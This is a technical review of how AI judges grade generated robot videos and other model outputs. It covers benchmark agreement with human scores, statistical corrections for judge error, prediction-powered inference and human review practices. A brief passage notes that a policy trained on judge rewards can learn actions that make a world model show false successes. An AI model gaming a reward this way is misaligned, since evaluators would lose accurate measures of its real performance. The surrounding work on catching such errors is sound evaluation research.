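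A generated video is evidence about a policy only if it is physically possible. Otherwise, the policy may appear to succeed because a cup slid into the gripper by itself, or to fail because the cup vanished. Throwing out the impossible videos can also distort the result, because world models have particular trouble with contact between objects. The videos that remain may include too many attempts in which the robot never touched anything.

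### How RoboJudge collected its human scores

The benchmark has 800 videos from 10 generators. They start from scenes in eight collections of recordings, seven real and one simulated, and show grippers (464 videos), human hands (215) and robot hands with fingers (121). Each video gets a score from 1 to 5 on physics and another on the instruction, and each score covers three aspects:

- For physics, the robot or hand keeps its shape, the objects and background persist, and contact and motion look realistic.
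- For the instruction, the right robot or hand acts, it handles the right object, and it fully reaches the goal.

The annotators scored physics without seeing the instruction, so a video of the wrong action could still get full marks for physics.

Twenty graduate-level annotators first practised in four rounds of 100 videos, with feedback on their disagreements. Exact agreement between two annotators rose from 32.8% to 52.9% of scores, and agreement within one point from 76.2% to 92.1%. For the benchmark itself, one annotator scored each video, another reviewed the scores and an expert made the final decision. This procedure should remove some mistakes, but after training, two annotators still gave different scores almost half the time.

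### How closely judges match people

Ma and colleagues compared 29 existing judges and one they trained themselves, RoboJudge-9B, with the human scores. The table shows six of these 30 judges. Its last row is derived from the squared error they give for random scores.

| Judge | Physics: correlation | Physics: mean squared error | Instruction: correlation | Instruction: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
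| RoboJudge-9B | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.61 | 1.95 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Seed-2.1-Lite | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.51 | 1.28 | 0.66 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.38 | 3.01 | 0.46 | 2.31 |
| Always answering 3 | undefined | 1.35 | undefined | 1.63 |

Most of the judges agree with people more on whether a video follows the instruction than on whether its physics is plausible. Physical faults can be small or brief, and GPT-5.5 overlooked duplicated stickers and extra hands. Judges also made mistakes about the outcome, as when Qwen3-VL-32B accepted a video in which a bottle landed beside its target.

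Gemini-3.7-Flash and Seed-2.1-Lite have almost the same correlation on physics, but Gemini's squared error is twice as large, and larger than that of a program that always answers 3. Gemini scored 65.5% of the videos lower than people did, which its correlation doesn't show. The smallest squared error a judge could reach if a developer shifted and stretched its scores is

variance of the human scores × (1 − correlation²).

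The variance is 1.35, which gives 0.84 for Gemini and 0.88 for Seed, so the two would be about equally good if a few labelled videos were used to set the scale. Without those labels, a developer who used Gemini and kept only videos with a physics score of at least 4 would lose many good ones.

Robotics models did poorly on physics, with correlations of at most 0.26. The best judge designed for generated video in general reached 0.42. A simple measure of similarity between a video's frames reached 0.39, slightly higher than Qwen3.5-9B's correlation.

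### What training added, and what more frames did not

RoboJudge-9B started as Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest judge in the table. Ma and colleagues trained it on 12,351 videos, of which 831 were real, successful demonstrations that got full marks on both scores. For the other videos, Gemini-3.5-Flash, GPT-5.5 and Seed-2.1-Lite proposed scores, and annotators revised the average of their scores. GPT-5.5 then rewrote the annotators' notes as explanations for the judge to learn from.

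The annotators saw these drafts, so RoboJudge-9B may have learned some of the three models' mistakes. This shouldn't have inflated its test score, because the test labels didn't start from such drafts. But RoboJudge-9B's training data included videos from all ten generators in the test, although from different scenes, and the same pool of annotators scored both sets. A new generator with unfamiliar faults would be a harder test.

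RoboJudge-9B leads Gemini-3.7-Flash by 0.034 on physics, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.078, so the two may be equally good. Ma and colleagues emphasise a clearer lead of 0.089 on a correlation that pools both kinds of score. That lead is larger than the lead on either score alone because Gemini gives much lower physics scores than people do, which lowers its correlation when the scores are pooled.

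The training also improved the judge's results on two outside tests, but not enough to make it dependable on either. On VideoPhy2, which has mostly non-robot videos, the correlation on physics rose from 0.18 to 0.35. On Physion-Eval, Youden's J rose from 0.06 to 0.09, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.55.

Showing GPT-5.5 more frames per second did not change its pooled correlation, which was 0.62 at two, four and eight frames per second. Qwen3.5-9B's correlation rose from 0.36 at two to 0.40 at four, but did not improve further at eight. The standard setup allowed at most 32 frames per video. If that limit also applied here, a video of eight seconds or more would have supplied 32 frames at both four and eight frames per second, so the highest setting may have shown little about whether more frames help.

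### RoboGaze reports what failed and when

A physics score of 2 doesn't tell a developer whether a hand went through a cup or the cup changed colour. Nguyen, Diep and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGaze*, describe a method that lists each failure with its type, time, severity and supporting evidence. It needs no training and runs one general VLM in several steps:

1. The model turns the instruction into a list of subtasks and describes the opening scene.
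2. It goes through the video in four-second windows and matches them to the subtasks.
3. For each subtask, it picks up to three of six categories of failure, such as physical plausibility or the robot's body, and looks for failures of those kinds.
4. It checks every suspected failure against the video again and rejects those with a better explanation, for example an object that seems to vanish but is only hidden.

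The researchers tested eight models on 914 generated clips, including 210 in which annotators saw no failure. With an ordinary prompt to reason step by step, the models judged an average of only 17% of those 210 clips to be free of failures. RoboGaze raised this to 85%. GLiDE, an existing method for finding glitches in video games, reached 68% when it used the same failure categories.

A model that has to list failures often invents some, whereas many judges are too lenient on real episodes. The final check does the most to prevent invented failures. With it, Gemma4-31B reported no failures in 86% of the flawless clips, compared with 21% without it. However, the check also lowered the share of severe failures the method found from 94% to 91%.

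RoboGaze also shows why the frame-rate result from RoboJudge may not apply to long videos. Its clips last up to 149 seconds, and 16 evenly spaced frames miss 68% of the failures in the longer clips. Going through the video window by window avoids most of this problem.

The annotators also found physics harder to judge, with a kappa of 0.63 for whether a clip contained a physical failure, compared with 0.81 for whether it contained a failure to follow the instruction. RoboGaze's remaining gap to human performance is largest in the categories where people disagree most. Some of the low physics correlations in RoboJudge may therefore come from uncertain labels rather than poor judges.

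The method also helped select videos for use as demonstrations. The researchers took six generated versions of each of 40 scenes and kept the half that RoboGaze ranked highest. Annotators considered 80% of these usable, compared with 71% of those selected with GLiDE and 65% of those selected with VideoScore2, a judge that gives only scores. Even a clip without visible failures may show a movement that a real robot couldn't carry out.

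### RoboAlign-R1's test of judges on 50 videos

In *RoboAlign-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to improve a world model. The judge, RoboAlign-Judge, scores each video out of 10: 3 points for following the instruction, 2 for completing the task, 2 for obeying physics, and 1 each for outcomes that match the actions, smooth video and realistic contact. The researchers compared it with eight general models on 50 videos that people had scored.

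| Judge | Correlation with people | Pairs of videos in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| RoboAlign-Judge | 0.89 | 87.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (its base model) | 0.58 | 62.4% |

These correlations are higher than those in RoboJudge, but the test was probably easier. Half of the 50 videos were real recordings that the researchers had damaged, for example by blurring them, shuffling their frames or cutting them short. RoboAlign-Judge was trained on recordings damaged in the same ways. With only 50 videos, the 95% interval for GPT-4.1's correlation is wide, from about 0.60 to 0.85. The general models are all from 2025 or earlier.

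A single total also mixes up the two questions. A flawless video of the wrong action can get 5 points, all for realism and consistency. A video that completes the task through impossible events can also get 5, all for following the instruction and achieving the result.

RoboAlign-Judge took about 2.8 seconds per video, so Wu and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate it and used the smaller model's scores to train the world model. The world model's average score from RoboAlign-Judge rose to 8.52, against 7.74 for the best competitor. Because the world model was trained on imitations of that judge's scores, a better test is the blind comparison, in which people preferred its videos in 59% to 67% of cases, depending on the competitor.

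This kind of reward could cause problems if developers use the world model to test policies. The reward depends on the instruction and the video but not on the robot's actions, so it rewards the world model for showing success even when those actions should have led to failure.

### How the two errors combine

Quevedo and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in WorldGym, after first testing it on real episodes. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.89 and it recognised 81% of the successes, which together imply that it passed about 3% of the failures. This was a favourable test, since GPT-4o averaged 0.69 across the sources in FailBench. They then had it grade generated videos, where the measured success rates depend on the world model's errors as well as the judge's.

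Suppose the world model shows success in 85% of the cases where the real robot would succeed and in 10% of those where it would fail. A policy that really succeeds 60% of the time then succeeds in 55% of the generated videos, and GPT-4o reports 46% (0.81 × 0.55 + 0.03 × 0.45). A policy that really succeeds 50% of the time gets 40%. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to less than 6. In general,

reported gap = true gap × J of the judge × J of the world model,

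where J is Youden's J, which applies to the world model in the same way as to the judge. Here the product is 0.78 × 0.75 = 0.585. The formula assumes that both error rates are the same for every policy and that the judge is as accurate on generated videos as on real ones.

Neither assumption is safe. Quevedo and colleagues tested a policy called OpenVLA in a world model that imitated a simulator, then made the policy worse by adding random noise to its actions. The table compares the policy's success rate in the simulator with the rate GPT-4o reported from the generated videos. The first row averages over four groups of tasks.

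| Policy | Simulator | World model and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| With slight noise | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With more noise | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With strong noise | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The system ranked the three noisy versions correctly, but it put the slightly noisy one, which almost always failed, level with or above the original. The figures are rough, with standard errors of up to 0.16, but the jump from 0.09 to 0.50 is too large to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the world model tends to generate false successes when the actions are unlike those it was trained on. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates as it did on real episodes, about 60% of the generated videos must have shown a success.

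The judge's instructions can add to the problem. Because the videos had low resolution, WorldGym's prompt instructed GPT-4o to ignore, when necessary, which object the robot handled. Putting any object in the basket then counts as success, even if the policy picked up the wrong one or the world model changed it. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes training policies on GPT-4o's verdicts, using a prompt that warns that the video may contain artifacts. This warning may keep the judge from failing an attempt over a flicker, but may also lead the judge to accept an impossible grasp. During training, a policy can also learn actions that make the world model show a false success.

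A stronger judge removes only part of the error. In October 2026, *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeated the WorldGym test with Claude Opus 5.5. Like the original test, it checked the judge on real episodes, in this case 24 successes and 24 failures. Even if the judge identified all 24 failures correctly, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 12%, and the check wouldn't show how the judge handles generated video.

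Evaluations based on generated videos can still rank policies well. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between VLM-graded success in a world model and real-world RoboArena results for eight policies. A correlation this high doesn't show that the success rates are accurate. In Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, people graded the generated videos, which removes the AI judge's errors but not the world model's. Their grades correctly identified the best and worst of eight policies and misordered only policies that performed similarly. Runway says the study tests rankings, not success rates.

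To measure the judge's error separately from the world model's, people can label a sample of the generated videos according to what they show and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. *GigaWorld-1* reports nearly perfect agreement on outcomes for a judge trained on generated videos, but finds that VLMs can't yet assess physical realism reliably enough for fine comparisons. Measuring the world model's error requires real trials from the same starting scenes, including trials of weak policies, since those are the ones WorldGym overrated.

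## Using the verdicts: correcting for the judge's errors and deciding what people must check

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs in each direction can calculate what those errors do to a success rate, and undo it. Here recall means recall on successes, and specificity is another name for recall on failures. In these terms, the earlier formula for a judge's reported rate is:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

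Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J, so the correction enlarges differences that the judge's errors had shrunk. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval.

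### A worked example with 100 labelled clips

Wu and Gao (2026), in *OSCAR*, use GPT-5 to judge videos that their world model generates. To check GPT-5, they gave it 100 RoboArena clips of real robots, 50 that people had labelled as successes and 50 as failures. It correctly labelled 33 of the successes and 45 of the failures, so its recall was 0.66, its specificity 0.90 and its J 0.56.

If this judge reports a success rate of 40%, the corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.56 = 54%. A reported 50% becomes 71%.

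Wu and Gao conclude that GPT-5 under-reports success. That is true only of policies that succeed in more than about 23% of their attempts (0.10 / 0.44). At that rate, the successes GPT-5 misses and the failures it accepts cancel out. A policy that succeeds in 5% of its attempts would get a reported rate of about 13%.

The corrected rates are less certain than they look, because 50 clips of each kind give only rough values for recall and specificity. Lee and colleagues' variance for the corrected rate is

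[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + t² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, r the recall, s the specificity, n the number of verdicts, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of labelled successes and failures. The table applies it to Wu and Gao's calibration. They had 65 generated videos per policy.

| Observed rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval with unlimited verdicts | 95% interval with 65 verdicts |
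|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | 39% to 68% | 28% to 79% |
| 50% | 71% | 54% to 89% | 44% to 99% |

Only more labels, not more verdicts, can shrink the interval below the figure in the third column. The mix of labels also matters a little. For an observed rate of 50%, under Lee and colleagues' rule, about 65 of the 100 labels would go to successes and 35 to failures, because recall is less certain here and counts for more when most attempts succeed. That would narrow the margin from 17 points to about 16.

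The overlap between the two intervals doesn't put the order of the policies in doubt, because both corrected rates use the same recall and specificity, and an error in either moves both rates together. If GPT-5 has the same error rates on both policies and verdicts are plentiful, the second policy is ahead by 14 to 25 points.

For a single policy, the 100 labels would have been more useful on that policy's own episodes. With 100 of those labelled by hand, a success rate of 54% could be measured to within about 10 points, against 14 points for the corrected verdicts. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats hand labelling. A judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures has to be right on at least 85% of each. At 85%, it beats hand labelling only for success rates near 50%, and at 90%, for rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot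 Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. On RoboGrade, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identifies about 95% of successes and 84% of failures, which would also be enough for a policy that succeeds half the time.

Another advantage of the formula over labelling by hand is that an evaluator can measure the judge's recall and specificity once and reuse them for every policy, of which Wu and Gao had seven. But this saves labels only if the judge's error rates are the same for all the policies.

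### Why the correction fails when error rates differ

Suppose policy A succeeds 50% of the time and policy B 40%. GPT-5 has a specificity of 0.90 on A but only 0.70 on B, because B's failures are mostly near misses. It reports success rates of 38% for A and 44% for B, which reverses their order. Correcting both rates with GPT-5's sensitivity and specificity on A gives 50% and 61%, so B's false lead grows from 6 points to 11. The lead grows because the formula divides the gap between the reported rates by J, whether the gap comes from a real difference between the policies or from a difference in the judge's error rates.

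Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was right. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the answer key. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09), but it did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead.

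| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Formula, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Formula, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +6 to +24 |

The shared correction gives the wrong answer about which model is better, with high apparent confidence. Calibrating the judge separately for each model avoids this error, but dividing by a J near zero makes the interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, explained below, correctly identifies the better model but misestimates the size of the difference by a factor of three.

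Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and checking whether the difference could be zero. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the difference in J was small enough to be chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

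Lee and colleagues justify reuse by assuming that a judge's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. Robot data give little support for this assumption. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), judges classified the outcomes of 200 episodes from each of three policies. Gemini 3.1 classified 47%, 63% and 44% of them correctly, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 stayed between 51% and 53%. These accuracies cover several kinds of outcome, so they can't be used in the formula, but a judge whose accuracy varies by 19 points between policies needs separate labels for each policy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a compromise, building the judge's error rates into the estimate and letting them differ between groups of outputs.

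A shared correction also can't fix a wrong ranking. It subtracts the same number from every observed rate and divides by the same J, which changes neither the order of the policies nor the correlation with their real success rates. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), GPT-5 judged 540 generated videos, and the resulting success rates for six policies correlated at 0.983 with the real ones. Correcting all six with one recall and one specificity would leave that correlation unchanged, even if it moved every success rate by 15 points.

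Wu and Gao measured GPT-5's error rates on real clips, and artifacts in generated video may change those rates. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored success less accurately when it also saw the generated view from the wrist camera, which contains more artifacts than the other views. Even if the error rates stayed the same, the formula would not correct the world model's own errors.

In Wu and Gao's results, GPT-5's raw success rates on generated video differed from the real rates by only 1.7 points on average across the seven policies. If GPT-5 misses a third of successes in generated video too, the match is this close either because the real rates were all near 23%, or because the world model showed too many successes and GPT-5 missed enough of them to compensate. In the second case, correcting only for GPT-5's errors would make the estimates worse.

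### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. Here the predictions are the judge's verdicts. Instead of estimating recall and specificity, the evaluator has people label a random sample of the same system's outputs and measures how far off the judge's rate is on that sample:

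estimate = judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled outputs).

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 videos of one policy and calls 56% of them successes. People label another 100 videos, chosen at random, and count 60 successes. On those 100, the judge misses 7 of the successes and counts 1 failure as a success, so its total is 54. That is 6 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the policy is 56 + 6 = 62%.

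The margin of error is about 6 points, compared with almost 10 for the 100 human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have had to label about 235 videos to get the same margin. The margin is smaller because the judge and the people rarely disagree about individual videos, and the net difference of 6 points doesn't affect it. If the judge had missed 14 successes and passed 8 failures, it would still have counted 54 successes and the estimate would still be 62%, but the margin would be the same as without the judge.

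A refined version, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight:

estimate = people's rate + weight × (judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs − judge's rate on the labelled outputs).

A weight of 1 gives the same estimate as before (60 + 56 − 54 = 62). The method uses the weight that gives the smallest variance, so a worthless judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The correction formula has no such safeguard, which is why it did so much worse on the biology questions.

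Prediction-powered inference needs a new set of labels for every system, and the labelled outputs must be a random sample of the ones the evaluator wants to know about. Lee and colleagues show that labels from a different set of outputs can give a wrong estimate. Suppose a judge has GPT-5's recall and specificity from Wu and Gao's calibration, and the labels come from easy tasks on which a policy succeeds 80% of the time. The judge reports 55% there, 25 points too low. On hard tasks with a true rate of 20%, it reports 21%. Adding the 25 points from the easy tasks gives 46%, while the correction formula gives the right answer, 20%. So old labels can be reused with the formula when the success rate has changed but the judge's error rates haven't. If the error rates may have changed, the evaluator needs fresh labels, and prediction-powered inference is usually the better way to use them.

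In robotics, researchers have mostly used the method with a simulator as the predictor and people scoring the real trials. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) recreated real objects in simulation and ran the policy on both the real and simulated versions. They used 60 of these pairs at a time, plus hundreds of other simulated objects. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. For the policy π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When the researchers left out π₀'s hardest starting position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the method didn't reduce the number of real trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success*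 (2026) uses the same method to combine real and simulated trials of fine manipulation.

The predictor could also be an AI judge's verdict on a generated video, and the trusted label could be a person's label of the real attempt from the same starting scene. The difference between the two would include both the world model's errors and the judge's, so one adjustment would correct for both. Wu and Gao already had the necessary pairs, since they generated their videos from real RoboArena sessions.

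### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on all such methods. If a judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, the judge's verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many there are.

The proof has two steps. First, the best any unbiased method can do is to make each human label worth

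1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Second, if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model succeeds, ρ² is at most 0.5, so each label is worth at most two.

An example with 100 answers shows why a high agreement rate isn't enough. A model gets 90 answers right, and a judge's verdicts are also correct on 90. If the judge flags all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones, ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If it misses 5 wrong answers and flags 5 right ones, each label is worth only 1.25. A judge that accepted every answer would also be correct on 90, but its verdicts would add no information.

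The theorem assumes that both labels and verdicts are yes or no, that people label a uniformly random sample, and that the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the success rate of the model being judged. Dorner and colleagues extend a similar limit to judges that return probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. In their experiments with models from 2024, yes-or-no verdicts made one human label worth more than two labels used alone only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was often well below a factor of two.

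Several situations escape the limit:

- The judge makes fewer errors than the model. With half as many, a label can be worth up to four.
- Judging is much easier than doing the task, as when the judge has a reference answer.
- There is plenty of data for training a specialised judge.
- People label some kinds of output more heavily than others instead of sampling uniformly. Dorner and colleagues found that at the frontier this rarely changed the picture much.

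For robots, the limit on how much labelling a judge can save depends more on the policy's success rate than on how the judge's abilities compare with the policy's. A judge that assesses 90% of episodes correctly can save a lot of labelling when the policy succeeds half the time, but can at most halve the work when the policy succeeds more than 90% of the time. With Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, a correlation of 0.72 would have allowed a saving of about half in the ideal case. They saved a quarter, partly because they used wider intervals that remain valid for small samples.

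### Monitoring a product with 21 judges

A company that runs judges on a live product usually wants to find the few outputs that need fixing, rather than estimate a rate. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, does this. Each of its 21 judges (the company calls them evaluators) looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error, flattery or a reply that breaks off. The judges check outputs afterwards and don't block any of them. Their flags go to analysts, who decide whether the product needs a change.

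False alarms had taken over the queue. Over six months the judges had flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second AI judge failed to confirm 94% of them. The team made three changes:

- A judge flags an output only if up to five runs of the same model all call it a failure. The first "pass" ends the process, so most outputs need only one run.
- Each judge uses the model that suits its task, chosen from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
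- Many of the rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous or to affect most of the response, or tell the judge to assess the response as a whole instead of failing it on one item in a checklist.

On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were correct rose from 0.6% (24 flags) to 48.9% (43 flags).

Such changes can easily hide real failures. If an output counts as a failure only when the judge flags it in five independent runs in a row, a harmless output that it flags in 10% of runs will be counted as a failure only 0.001% of the time. But a real failure that it flags in 90% of runs will be missed 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The team therefore wrote 570 severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge, and tested the judges on them. The final versions caught all 570. Before the changes, the weakest judge had caught 73% of its share.

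The result is encouraging for severe failures, but less obvious ones remain untested, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The team chose the settings on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure the improvement. It also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but all the new ones by hand, so the 0.6% and 48.9% are not quite comparable, although the checking can hardly explain a difference this large. The 21 judges exclude five others, which checked whether a reply followed every instruction in a conversation and still raised too many false alarms.

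### What people should check

MagicSchool's analysts review the flags, so they can measure how many flags are right but not how many failures the judges missed. To find missed failures, people have to check outputs that passed. A random sample of passes will contain some failures if they are common, but almost none if they are rare. In that case, the practical substitute is to plant known failures and count how many the judges catch.

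People can also focus their checks on outputs where two automatic methods disagree. *PROVE* (2026) introduces a method for judging robots that move around and handle objects, and compares it with a benchmark's built-in success rules on four policies. Success rates were 12 to 40 points higher under the built-in rules. Annotators who didn't know which method had given each label reviewed all 8,677 disagreements, about a third of the episodes, and agreed with *PROVE* in 95% of them. One policy, RLDX-1, dropped from second place to last.

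Reviewing only the cases where two judges disagree can't reveal errors they share, so people should also review some cases where the judges agree. Suppose two judges disagree on 100 of 1,000 episodes, and people review those 100 plus a random 50 of the other 900. Each of the 50 stands for 18 episodes, so if people find 2 errors among them, the best estimate is 36 shared errors among the 900. Pooling the 150 reviewed episodes would give a misleading error rate because disagreements are overrepresented.

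The following rules suit most uses:

- Label a random sample from every system being compared, without showing the labellers the verdicts. Use this sample to estimate error rates and success rates.
- Review disagreements between judges, or between a judge and an automatic check, and keep these labels apart from the random sample unless the calculation weights them properly.
- Review every flag before changing a product because of it, and a sample of the passes.
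- When a ranking is close, label more outputs from the systems in question. More verdicts won't help if the judge favours one of them.
- When a judge supplies rewards, have people watch the highest-scoring attempts throughout training.
- Where one missed failure could hurt someone, have a person check each case. A corrected average says nothing about which verdicts are wrong.

### When to check the judge again

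A provider can change a judge without the user doing anything. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to the model behind the factual accuracy judge lowered the pass rate from 97% to 11% in one day. The product hadn't become worse, but the team needed time to establish that.

To guard against changes in the judge, an evaluator can keep the same model version where the provider allows it and maintain a private set of labelled outputs. After any change to the model, prompt, rubric, cutoff or video settings, the evaluator reruns the judge on this set and recalculates its recall and specificity. This requires no new labels because the outputs are the same. Running both the old and new judges on current outputs also distinguishes a change in the judge from a change in the product.

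A judge's error rates can change when the system it evaluates changes, so old labels are not enough. In a controlled experiment in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a robot policy for a task with a tray improved, and the judge accepted fewer failures of one kind in total. But it accepted a larger share of those that remained, because most of them now happened below the tray's rim, where the fixed camera showed little. An evaluator who kept using the old specificity would have overestimated the new policy. Each major version of a policy or model therefore needs its own labelled sample, and so does a new camera, a new set of tasks or a switch from real to generated video.

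### What to report

Fiedler gives a seven-point checklist for evaluations that rely on an AI judge. The list below combines it with the details that matter for the kinds of output covered so far:

- The quantity estimated, such as one system's success rate or the difference between two, and whether the figure comes from raw or corrected verdicts. If corrected, the method.
- The judge's exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the number of runs, any cutoff, and the treatment of ties and missing verdicts. For video, also the number of frames and the camera views.
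- Who supplied the reference labels, how they chose the outputs, how often they agreed with one another, and whether the outputs were real or generated.
- The number of labelled successes and failures for each system.
- Recall and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals, and J.
- For comparisons, whether the systems share one calibration, and the difference in J between them with its interval.
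- A confidence interval for the final result that includes the uncertainty from the labels, with a statement of what else it covers.
- Which verdicts people reviewed, how many they overturned, and when someone last checked the judge.

If J is low or differs clearly between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.
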